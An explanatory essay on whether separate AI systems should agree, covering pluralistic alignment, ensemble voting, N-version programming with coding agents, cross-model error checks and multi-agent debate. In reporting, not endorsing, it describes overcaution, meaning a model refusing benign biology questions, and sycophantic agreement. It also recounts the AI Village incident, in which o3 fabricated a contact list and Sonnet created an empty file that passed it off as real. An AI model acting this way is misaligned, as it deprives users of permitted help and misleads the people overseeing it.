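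Sometimes the old behaviour is clearly better. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave three versions of Claude Opus the same 141 prompts about biological research. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were almost indistinguishable, but 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them benign. However, if the older versions had been answering dangerous requests, matching them would have been a mistake. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, treats a changed outcome as a reason to inspect the request, since the change may be an improvement.

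Harmful changes are hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines six updates to small open-weight models and finds no single warning sign that worked for every task and update. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly improved overall accuracy in only one of the three cases they describe in detail, because the old model got some answers wrong that the new one would have got right.

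These methods keep each model close to its own predecessor. Even if Anthropic and Google both used them perfectly, the existing differences between Claude and Gemini would remain. Training both to imitate one model would bring them closer, but both would also learn that model's errors.

### Questions with several good answers

Some differences do not need to be fixed. Suppose someone asks whether to move an elderly parent into a care home. Two systems could give different but equally good advice because one gives more weight to the parent's independence and the other to safety. Families and societies also weigh these differently.

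Developers cannot always settle such questions by vote. Suppose a third of people rank privacy first, safety second and free expression third. Another third rank safety first, free expression second and privacy third, and the rest rank free expression first, privacy second and safety third. Two-thirds of people then prefer privacy to safety, two-thirds safety to free expression, and two-thirds free expression to privacy, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking to put in a specification. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) refers to such limits and describes an alternative in which different stakeholders set their own targets. It describes this approach as especially important when agents represent several parties.

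Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to build AI systems that respect this variety. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three forms. In Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable, a model presents all the reasonable answers. In steerable pluralism, it adopts a perspective that someone chooses. In distributional pluralism, its answers match the proportions of views in a particular population, so if 60% of people would choose the care home, the model would recommend it in 60% of its answers.

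These forms affect divergence differently. If every system gave the same survey of reasonable answers, each response would include a range of views, but the systems would not diverge. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives, so pluralism does not require many models. Steering deliberately makes copies of one model diverge. With distributional pluralism, two people who asked the care-home question would get opposite recommendations 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). This reflects the population's views, but it would be hard to justify to someone who based a major decision on one random answer.

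Organisations may also want AI systems to follow the organisation's own policies. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely models followed organisations' ways of making decisions. In one field, models that differed greatly in how closely they did so were about equally accurate. An organisation that checked only a model's decisions could therefore wrongly believe that the model had adopted its policy.

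A model can also seem pluralistic because it agrees with everyone. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on people's approval encourages this. Two users with opposite opinions about care homes would then get opposite advice, and neither would learn why someone might disagree.

### Fixed limits with room for variation

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems should not reflect some widely held values at all. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe in the course of one's duties is never justifiable. A model that adapted to local opinion might help people pay bribes, which would reinforce the system that made bribery seem normal.

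One proposal is a "floor" that every AI system must respect. A system should try to solve the user's problem competently, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above that floor, systems can follow different local conventions and weigh values such as economic growth and conservation differently. For example, a system may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial, however much that would help sales.

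This proposal keeps uniformity where the case for it is strongest. Every system should refuse a dangerous request, but their advice about a care home need not be identical. The OpenAI models already responded this way to questions about self-defence. They all refused to explain how to make a gun but differed in what other help they offered.

The proposed floor may not exclude everything that Kazeev and Phan want it to. They object to models endorsing the physical punishment of children, but the practice is lawful in the home in over 130 jurisdictions, and a model could describe it accurately and honestly. Evidence that it harms children rules out endorsing it only if the model puts the child's welfare above the parent's wishes. A rule about harm or children's rights would exclude such endorsements directly, but people disagree about such rules. Kazeev and Phan chose accuracy, competence,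 honesty and lawfulness because each can be judged against something other than public opinion.

Lawfulness is also an awkward basis for uniformity, because laws differ. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that AI should support predictable and impartial rules, rather than obey every statute. They still want developers to comply with laws that require a model to omit information, such as the European "right to be forgotten", and to disclose the omission where they can. If a government requires models to make false statements, developers have to obey or leave the market. The same floor could therefore produce different answers in different countries.

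Even an agreed limit needs interpretation. Zhang and colleagues' judges had the full text of one specification and still reached only moderate agreement. A narrow rule such as "do not invent testimonials" would probably be easier to apply consistently than an instruction to be objective. Narrow limits would also reduce the damage from mistaken refusals. When one model wrongly refuses a harmless biology question, a researcher can try another, but that would not help if every system applied the same overcautious rule.

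Somebody also has to choose the limits. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the limits with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. They think this needs no new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already set the standards in practice. They answer the objection that this is undemocratic by arguing that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that training on people's preferences currently favours whichever people a company happened to sample.

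Those are good reasons not to let a company's raters set the limits, but they do not give benchmark writers the authority to do so. People who can only challenge a rule have less say than people who help make it. Legislatures have a better claim to decide which dangers justify a ban, but each has authority only in its own country. Setting limits for every AI system would therefore require agreement between countries, which is more likely on a short list of serious dangers than on a complete ranking of values.

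No law or standard in force appears to require separate AI systems to agree with one another, or to differ. According to Kazeev and Phan, the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI principles address safety, rights, transparency, accountability and risk, but do not require systems to reproduce the range of users' preferences. American regulators' four-fifths threshold for hiring compares groups, so it would not reveal that every employer had rejected the same person. Laws can still affect divergence indirectly. If one country bans a kind of content and its neighbour allows it, systems in the first country become more alike, but may differ more from those in the neighbouring country.

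## Does disagreement between AI systems reveal their errors?

If separate AI systems are going to keep giving different answers, people can at least use the differences to look for mistakes. Suppose three systems each answer yes/no questions with 80% accuracy, their errors are independent, and the majority's answer wins. The vote is right when all three systems are right or when exactly two are:

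0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If three systems are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, because when one system makes a mistake, the other two usually outvote it. But if all three share one answer half the time, and that answer is right 80% of the time, voting adds nothing in those cases, and overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 89.6% + 0.5 × 80% = 84.8%.

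| | Independent errors | One shared answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| **All three right** | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| **Two right, one wrong** | 38.4% | 19.2% |
| **One right, two wrong** | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| **All three wrong** | 0.8% | 10.4% |

Shared answers make the vote less accurate, but they weaken disagreement as a warning of errors much more. A person who checked every question on which the independent systems disagreed would check 48% of the questions and catch 92% of the vote's errors. With shared answers, they would check 24% of the questions and catch only 32% of the errors, because the systems are usually unanimous when the vote is wrong.

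Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to an odd number of voters who choose between two options, are each right with the same probability above one half, and make independent errors. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is 80% accurate, the majority is right 94.2% of the time with five voters and 98.8% with eleven. In the example with shared answers, the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however many systems vote.

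Voting lowers accuracy when the voters are right less than half the time. If three independent systems are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time. This matters because accuracy varies from question to question. On the earlier test with an easy half and a hard half, where each system gets 60% of the hard questions right, a vote of three reaches only 82.4%. If each got 40% of the hard questions right, voting would lower overall accuracy from 70% to 67.6%.

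### Averaging forecasts

When systems forecast a number, people can average the forecasts instead of counting votes. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied groups of neural networks that work this way. They called the amount of disagreement within a group its ambiguity, and the relation between ambiguity and error is now known as the ambiguity decomposition:

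squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose the true value is 10 and two systems forecast 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The average forecast is 10.5, and each forecast is 2.5 away from it, so the spread is 2.5² = 6.25. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25, which matches (10.5 − 10)².

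The proof splits each forecast's error into two parts. If y is the true value, f is one system's forecast and m is the average forecast, then

f − y = (f − m) + (m − y)

Squaring this gives the squares of the two parts plus the cross term 2(f − m)(m − y). Averaging over the systems removes the cross term, because the deviations above and below m cancel out. The squared error of the average forecast can therefore never be larger than the average squared error of the systems, whether or not their errors are independent.

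But a large spread doesn't show that the average is accurate. If the two systems forecast 13 and 18 when the true value is 10, their spread is still 6.25, but the squared error of the average is 30.25. Calculating the spread requires only the forecasts, while calculating the error also requires the true value. Krogh and Vedelsby therefore estimated the group's error by combining ambiguity with cross-validation, which tests networks on examples they weren't trained on.

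Making the systems disagree for its own sake doesn't help either. Differences are useful when the systems err in opposite directions, not when one is simply worse. If the second system forecasts 20 instead of 13, the spread rises from 6.25 to 36, but the average squared error rises from 6.5 to 52, and the squared error of the average from 0.25 to 16.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

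Engineers used separate versions of a program to catch errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and adopts the majority output. If the programs fail independently, they should rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities, working separately, each write a program that used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more.

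Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the 127 expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Shared teaching does not seem to explain the overlap, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved students from both universities. One fault arose when programs checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180° if that point is in the middle and 0° if it is at an end, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

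Knight and Leveson had tested only one small program, and they thought N-version programming might still provide the required reliability with more versions. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused these critics of misdescribing it.

Independence is also hard to prove for the software that needs it most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail. For example, if two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 10 billion runs on average. Testers would need many times that number of runs to check this rate.

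Some systems use disagreement as an alarm instead of putting the outputs to a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railway software turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. Neither system had to work out which program was right, because each had a safe response. Neither would have detected a fault that made both programs produce the same wrong output.

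### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost, but AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment using 23 models and three programming languages. Each of the 69 combinations of model and language produced one program from the original specification, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests.

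The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million shared test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115.36 expected if they failed independently. Of the 210 possible pairs among the programs that failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same cases. Many of these pairs used different coding agents or programming languages, so changing either did not guarantee different errors.

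Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 3.

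To measure the benefit of voting, Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs:

| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| **Number tested** | 48 | 17,296 |
| **Average failures per million cases** | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| **Never failed** | 27 (56%) | 11,844 (68%) |
| **Most failures** | 10,469 | 419 |

The number of faultless groups overstates how much voting helped, because 27 of the single programs never failed either. Any group with at least two of those programs must be faultless, since two programs can outvote the third. Of the 11,844 faultless groups, 10,296 were of this kind. Among the 7,000 groups with fewer than two of those programs, voting removed every failure in only 1,548, or 22%.

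The fall in average failures also depends heavily on one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. Voting protects well against a program like this because the other two members of its group can outvote it. It protects much less against a mistake that several programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. A developer who chose programs at random would do better with three than with one. But the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first 200 tests all passed the full million too, so on this task a developer would have done better with one Codex program than with an average group of three. The developer could not have known this from the first 200 tests, because all 48 programs had passed them.

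Some mistakes may start in the specification, which every program shares. Knight and Leveson thought their specification was sound because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. Ron and colleagues nevertheless traced some failures to uncertainty about how programs should compare angles. According to Shape of Code, no known published study measures how much a shared specification contributes to common mistakes. Knight and Leveson describe one remedy from earlier work, which is to write two specifications independently and compare them before programming starts.

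### How much of the benefit survives?

Results from one missile program might not apply to other tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming competitions. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, and the researchers discarded any program that failed one of three basic tests. They then measured how much voting among the remaining programs improved reliability.

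They compared this improvement with what independent failures would have produced:

effectiveness = actual gain from voting / gain expected from independence

For example, if voting should raise reliability from 0.88 to 0.95 but only raises it to 0.91, its effectiveness is 0.03 / 0.07, or about 0.43. The researchers found these average values:

| | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| **All combinations** | 0.43 | 0.44 |
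| **All from one model** | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| **From at least two models** | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. This was less than half of the possible gain, and the share hardly changed between three programs and five. Using different models helped most. Using different programming languages helped a little, and changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

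The choice of models mattered too. Programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, and combining five of them achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. But no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. A developer who knows which model is best may therefore gain nothing by adding others.

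The programs' faults were also more alike than their failures suggested. In one problem, which asks whether values on a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same mistake of relying on overall properties, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Two programs can therefore disagree on many tests and still share a flaw that will make them fail together on others.

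Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found the opposite trend on multiple-choice questions. But Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers themselves, while Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test. The weaker models in the Nogueira study also shared simple faults that the strongest models avoided, such as writing programs that ran too slowly. The study did not include the largest models available, so it is unclear whether their failures would be even more distinctive.

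The gain may have fallen short partly because some tests were harder than others. The calculation of expected gain assumes that all tests are equally hard, but failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest ones allowed. As with the easy and hard questions, this overlap could occur even if the models had nothing else in common.

### A second model as an alarm

When two AI systems disagree, there is no majority to indicate which is wrong, but one system can still help detect errors in the other's answer. This is most useful when a model is confidently wrong, because its own uncertainty is then low and doesn't indicate the error. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes a method in which a second model reads the first model's answer and assigns a probability to each token, with low probabilities suggesting an error. In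 one example, Llama-3-8B wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability.

If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its surprise is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

If the second model gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9, the score is about 1.1. If it gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the score is 10, and a person or a stronger model might check the answer. The method needs no correct answers for comparison, and the second model doesn't have to write anything. The researchers also tried measuring how widely the second model spread its probabilities across the possible tokens at each position, instead of using the probability it gave the actual token.

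They evaluated these signals with AUROC, the probability that a randomly selected wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly selected right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73 and the first model's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. But on trivia questions without a supporting passage, the first model's uncertainty was the better signal, at 0.78 against 0.75.

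Gorbett and Jana also compared ways of using the second model, leaving out pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy:

| Signal | MMLU | Trivia with a passage | Trivia without a passage | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second model's surprise** | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| **Second model's uncertainty** | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| **Asking the second model if the answer is right** | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
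| **Comparing the two models' answers** | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Asking the second model for its opinion was nearly useless on three of the four tests. Having it answer the question itself and checking whether the answers matched worked best, especially in mathematics. This takes more computation, because the second model has to write a full answer to every question. The surprise score is therefore better for quick screening than for a final check. It can also penalise a right answer that the second model would have worded differently.

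Disagreement doesn't reveal an error when the second model makes the same mistake as the first. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a passage, the surprise score was worse than guessing at detecting errors, at 0.42, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate on that test.

On MMLU, a second model of the same size but from another family could work as well as a much stronger one. On the trivia questions, stronger second models did better, presumably because they knew facts the first model didn't. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Gorbett and Jana did not test a weaker model checking a stronger one, so their results do not show how to check the most capable system available.

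### When every system agrees and is wrong

*Harnessing Disagreement* measures how many errors an alarm of this kind would miss. Its two agents, neither of which is a language model, rate the severity of alerts on a computer network. One is a random forest, and the other finds the five most similar alerts in its training data and copies their most common rating. The agents were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of 82,332 alerts. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of alerts, but both were wrong on 13.4%.

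Disagreement was still a useful signal. The agents gave different ratings to about 14% of alerts, and the system's final rating was wrong on about 64% of these, compared with 14% of the alerts on which they agreed. Part of this difference comes from the system's rule of adopting the more severe rating whenever the agents disagreed, even if that rating was too high. But because the agents agreed far more often than they disagreed, 57.2% of the system's errors occurred when they agreed.

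The most dangerous errors are alerts that the system rates as less severe than they are. The study reports that 90.6% of these errors occurred when the agents agreed. This figure understates how useful disagreement is as a warning, because it counts only the errors left after the system adopted the more severe rating in each disagreement. That rule removed 92.8% of the dangerous errors among the disagreements. Without it, only about 41% of dangerous errors would have occurred when the agents agreed.

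The study also argues that disagreement is a less reliable warning of errors when agents are more accurate. A larger random forest was slightly more accurate than a smaller one (80.7% against 80.3%), but with the larger forest the agents disagreed less often and the rate of dangerous errors rose from 1.83% to 2.18%. The same pattern appeared on hospital records. These changes are too small to establish a general rule, though they fit the finding that more accurate language models make more similar errors.

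Replacing the agent that looks up similar cases with a support vector machine, which learns boundaries between categories, had mixed results. On the network alerts, the change increased disagreement and reduced dangerous errors by 0.64 percentage points. On the hospital records, the new agent made many of the same errors as the random forest, and dangerous errors rose by 3.1 percentage points. Different designs do not guarantee that two systems will fail on different cases, so a developer has to test whether they do.

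Other signals can catch some of the errors that disagreement misses. When both agents rated an alert as normal but with low confidence, the system sent it to a human analyst. These alerts, 6.8% of the total, added to the analysts' work. Organisations could also have people check a random sample of unanimous answers. This would find only a few of the errors, but it would let organisations estimate how often the systems are wrong together.

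### Can a diverse team beat its best member?

Some researchers make the broader claim that a diverse team can solve problems its best member cannot. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse teams of AI agents than from a single superintelligent one. They expect such teams to consider more solutions, keep unpopular ideas alive longer, and let some members take risks while others focus on accuracy.

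The bacterial theory of stomach ulcers is an example of an unpopular idea that proved correct. Most researchers blamed excess acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few researchers kept studying them and turned out to be right. The case shows that early agreement can hide an error. It doesn't show how often dissent is worthwhile, because successful minorities are easier to remember than the many that were wrong.

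Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. It concerns people who improve a solution step by step, using different methods, and take over from one another when they get stuck. Suppose an expert improves a bridge design until it scores 90 out of 100, then gets stuck. Four more experts with the same methods would also stop at 90. But a weaker designer, who would reach only 75 alone, might try a different material and raise the expert's design to 94. The theorem, which Hong and Page summarised as "diversity trumps ability", gives conditions under which a randomly selected group does better than a group of the best individuals.

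The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. Romaniega (2023) argues that Page and the political theorist Hélène Landemore have also misstated the conditions of their theorem when applying it.

The theorem's result depends heavily on those conditions. The theorem assumes that whenever a solution can be improved, someone in the population knows how to improve it. A large enough random group will include that person, so it never gets permanently stuck. The best individuals, if selected from a large enough population, are all copies of the single best one and get stuck in the same places. The theorem therefore compares a group that has every useful method with one that has no variety. Real experts are not identical, and a team of language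 models trained on much of the same text may have no member that can improve a solution when the others are stuck.

In Nogueira and colleagues' coding experiments, no combination of models beat the best one, which also seems to contradict the claim. But those experiments combined programs by voting, while Hong and Page's problem-solvers build on one another's work and can recognise an improvement. If three systems each solve 60% of problems independently, a majority is right on only 64.8%, but at least one is right on 93.6%. A team that can check answers, for example by timing a program or having a computer verify a proof, can get most of that benefit. Without such a check, the right answer can lose the vote, as it sometimes did on the Colombian law questions.

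## How should AI systems that disagree reach a decision?

When AI systems disagree and nobody can quickly check which one is right, the systems could vote, discuss the question or let an arbiter choose. They could also look for outside evidence, take the most cautious option or escalate the case to a person.

In one case from *Knowing When to Escalate*, five agents judged whether a platform should keep a post that read, "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." All five ran on the same model, but each had instructions to take a different perspective. The agents focused on harm and on community norms favored removing the post, while those focused on free expression and on the law favored keeping it.

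### One post, six procedures

If the agents voted, the fifth agent, whose job was to consider the context, would cast the deciding vote. Voting would be quick, but the result would depend on who chose the panel, because replacing one agent could reverse it. Voting is easier to justify when the question has a right answer and most of the agents are likely to find it.

These agents had identified much the same features of the post, including the degrading language and the political context, but weighed them differently. Discussion would help if one agent had misread the post or noticed something the others had missed. Here, it could settle the disagreement only if one side gave up the perspective it was there to represent.

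An arbiter, such as a senior agent or a written policy, would make decisions more consistent, but it would also apply its own priorities to every close case. This matters less when agents disagree about a convention, such as whether to write the row or the column first, because the arbiter then needs only the authority to settle the matter, not good judgment.

The post doesn't say who "these people" are, but outside evidence might settle the case. The rest of the conversation could show whether the writer meant a city council or an ethnic group. If it didn't, the agents would still disagree.

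Acting cautiously is difficult here because removing the post restricts speech and keeping it up may hurt people. The platform could leave it up but stop recommending it until someone has looked at it, and that change would be easy to undo. Caution works better when one option is clearly safe, as when the Swedish railway software turned the signals red.

Finally, the platform could ask a person. But people who had rated this post also disagreed about it (0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the decision might depend on which reviewer got it. A small panel would be slower but less arbitrary.

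| What the systems disagree about | Procedure most likely to help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **A fact that someone can check** | Outside evidence | Checking may take too long |
| **A fact that nobody can check in time** | A vote | Shared errors can win |
| **A question on which each system has different information** | Discussion | Systems may copy the majority instead of sharing what they know |
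| **A convention** | An arbiter or a published rule | Every owner has to accept it |
| **Value priorities** | Escalation to people with the authority to decide | Reviewers are slow and may disagree |
| **The interests of different principals** | Negotiation, or an arbiter both sides accept | Each side may misstate its interests |

Caution can buy time in any of these cases if a safe and reversible option exists.

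### Does debate improve the answer?

In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate as a way to make language models more accurate. In a typical version, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and answer again. After a few rounds, the majority's answer becomes the final one. Since the method ends with a vote, any improvement could come from the vote instead of the debate.

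*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of debate from that of voting. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and people's preferences between AI answers. The study compared a vote on their first answers with a vote after debate. In another version, a central agent combined the others' answers in each round, which was the closest the study came to testing an arbiter.

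| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| **Vote without debate** | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| **Vote after two rounds of debate** | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| **Vote after five rounds of debate** | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| **Two rounds with a central agent** | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The central agent did worse than a single agent working alone. It was a copy of the same model, so this result is weak evidence of how an arbiter would do if it knew more than the agents it judged.

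Voting without debate did best on average, but for Qwen its lead came entirely from the two mathematics tests. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time before debate and 76% after two rounds. On the other five tests, debate averaged about 70% and voting 69%, but debate needed 15 answers per question instead of five, and the rounds had to run one after another.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how agents change their minds, which works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an agent starts with three white balls for the right answer and two black balls for the wrong one. It answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so its first answer has a 60% chance of being right. After each round, it adds a ball for every answer it saw in that round, including its own, white if the answer was right and black if it was wrong.

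If all five agents start this way, each expects to see three right answers and two wrong ones. It then expects to have six white balls out of ten, which is still 60%. In a lucky round with five right answers, its belief in the right answer rises to 80%, and in a round with only one, it falls to 40%. In general, if an agent has S balls, a share p of them white, and sees n answers that are each right with probability p, then

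expected new share = (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

In this model, each agent's chance of being right is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value. Debate can move a particular group towards the truth or away from it, but on average it leaves each agent as likely to be right as before.

The final vote can still get worse, because after a round of debate all five agents have seen the same answers and are more likely to make the same mistake. In the example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before debate and 66.7% after one round, even though each agent's accuracy remains 60%.

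### What the model leaves out

The theorem's crucial assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a valid proof has no more influence than a guess. The theorem also requires each agent to be as likely to be right as the average of the agents it listens to, itself included. Copies of one model meet this condition, but an expert among novices does not. An extension of the theorem covers mixed groups, where a measure of the whole group's belief stays constant instead.

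The theorem describes what happens if agents treat one another's answers as votes. Researchers have to test whether real models do this, so the theorem doesn't prove that debate is useless.

Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round. But on formal logic, the Qwen agents' majority vote fell from 55.6% after two rounds to 47.6% after five. On arithmetic, it fell to 67%, well below the 81% that one agent scored alone. The model does not predict such a large loss, which suggests seeing other answers sometimes made these agents worse.

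A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, made little difference to the comparison. On school mathematics, it scored 94.3% by voting and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. Debate did beat voting on medical questions, by 84.2% to 82.4%, when the small agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. On mathematics, with roles such as lawyer and economist, debate lost to voting by 80.3% to 93.7%.

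These models are all old, and stronger ones may be better at recognising a good argument. The tests gave every agent the same question and facts, so the agents had only their reasoning to share. But in the maze task each agent had only part of the map, so they had to talk. The results therefore support starting with a vote when agents have the same information, and saving discussion for when they don't.

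### When agents give way

Debate can also fail through conformity, where an agent adopts an answer because the majority holds it, not because of new evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes this from cases where agents make the same mistake before they talk. It attributes conformity to training that rewards models for being agreeable, and cites experiments by Weng and colleagues that found substantial conformity in a range of leading models. It also cites Zhu and colleagues, who report that how readily an agent conforms depends strongly on its confidence in its first answer.

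Groups can agree before they have shared what they know. *Knowing When to Escalate* cites HiddenBench, a 2026 study in which each agent has some of the information and the group has to combine it. The groups of language models settled on an answer too early, within two rounds.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests how much accuracy agents lose by conforming. They stopped any agent that had given the right answer from changing it. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83%, compared with 71% in ordinary debate. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. The difference also overstates the accuracy lost to conformity, since an agent that reaches the right answer by luck has to keep it.

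The researchers then tried a rule that a real system could use, under which an agent keeps its answer if the majority agrees with it. This raised accuracy to about 75%, still below the 77% from voting without debate.

Using models from different companies does not reliably prevent conformity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for it, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

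Research on mixing models gives inconsistent results. *Preserving Disagreement* cites one study in which a varied group of models reasoned more accurately when it gave confident votes more weight, and another in which mixing models did not reduce convergence in debates on questions with right answers. *Knowing When to Escalate* cites a third, in which debate between different models could reduce accuracy because the agents gave in to one another, especially in longer exchanges. Different models may make different errors when they vote, yet be no better at resisting a majority.

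### Keeping different values apart

On a question of values, the aim may be to compare different views rather than to reach agreement. A city that asks several agents about housing policy may want to know how people who care most about security, simplicity or results would judge each option. If all the agents choose the same option for the same reasons, the city learns very little.

*Preserving Disagreement* tested whether using different models would help. In each of 120 simulated deliberations, three agents argued for one policy each. Seven evaluators then read the debate and ranked the policies, each from an assigned perspective. In 50 deliberations, all the agents and evaluators ran on the same small Mistral model. In the other 70, the evaluators ran on seven different models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

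The study scored how concentrated the seven evaluators' first choices were, from 14% for a 3–2–2 split to 100% for a unanimous choice. On a question about child welfare, using different models reduced the average score from 70.9% to 46.1%, which means the largest group shrank from about 5.6 evaluators to 4.5. On housing, the average score fell from 46.0% to 22.9%, and the largest group shrank from about 4.5 evaluators to 3.4.

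Both effects are large. The first, 0.58, means that in a random pair with one deliberation of each kind, the single-model deliberation would be more concentrated about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. For housing, the effect is 0.50 and the figure is 75%.

The winning policy often changed too. With a single model, public housing won 23 of 25 housing deliberations. With different models, rent control won 15 of 35, public housing won 12, deregulation won three, and five ended in ties. On child welfare, the same option nearly always won, perhaps because it offered families the most help.

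The evaluators never saw one another's rankings, so they could not have copied each other. The single model's agreement must have come from its own tendencies and from the debate that all the evaluators had read. Secret ballots can therefore fail to remove an artificial consensus.

More disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the agents represent their perspectives well, since a model may disagree because it has forgotten its role. In the study, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each evaluator's reasons fitted its assigned values. In pairs of perspectives that ought to conflict, both evaluators reasoned faithfully only 55% of the time on child welfare and 45% on housing.

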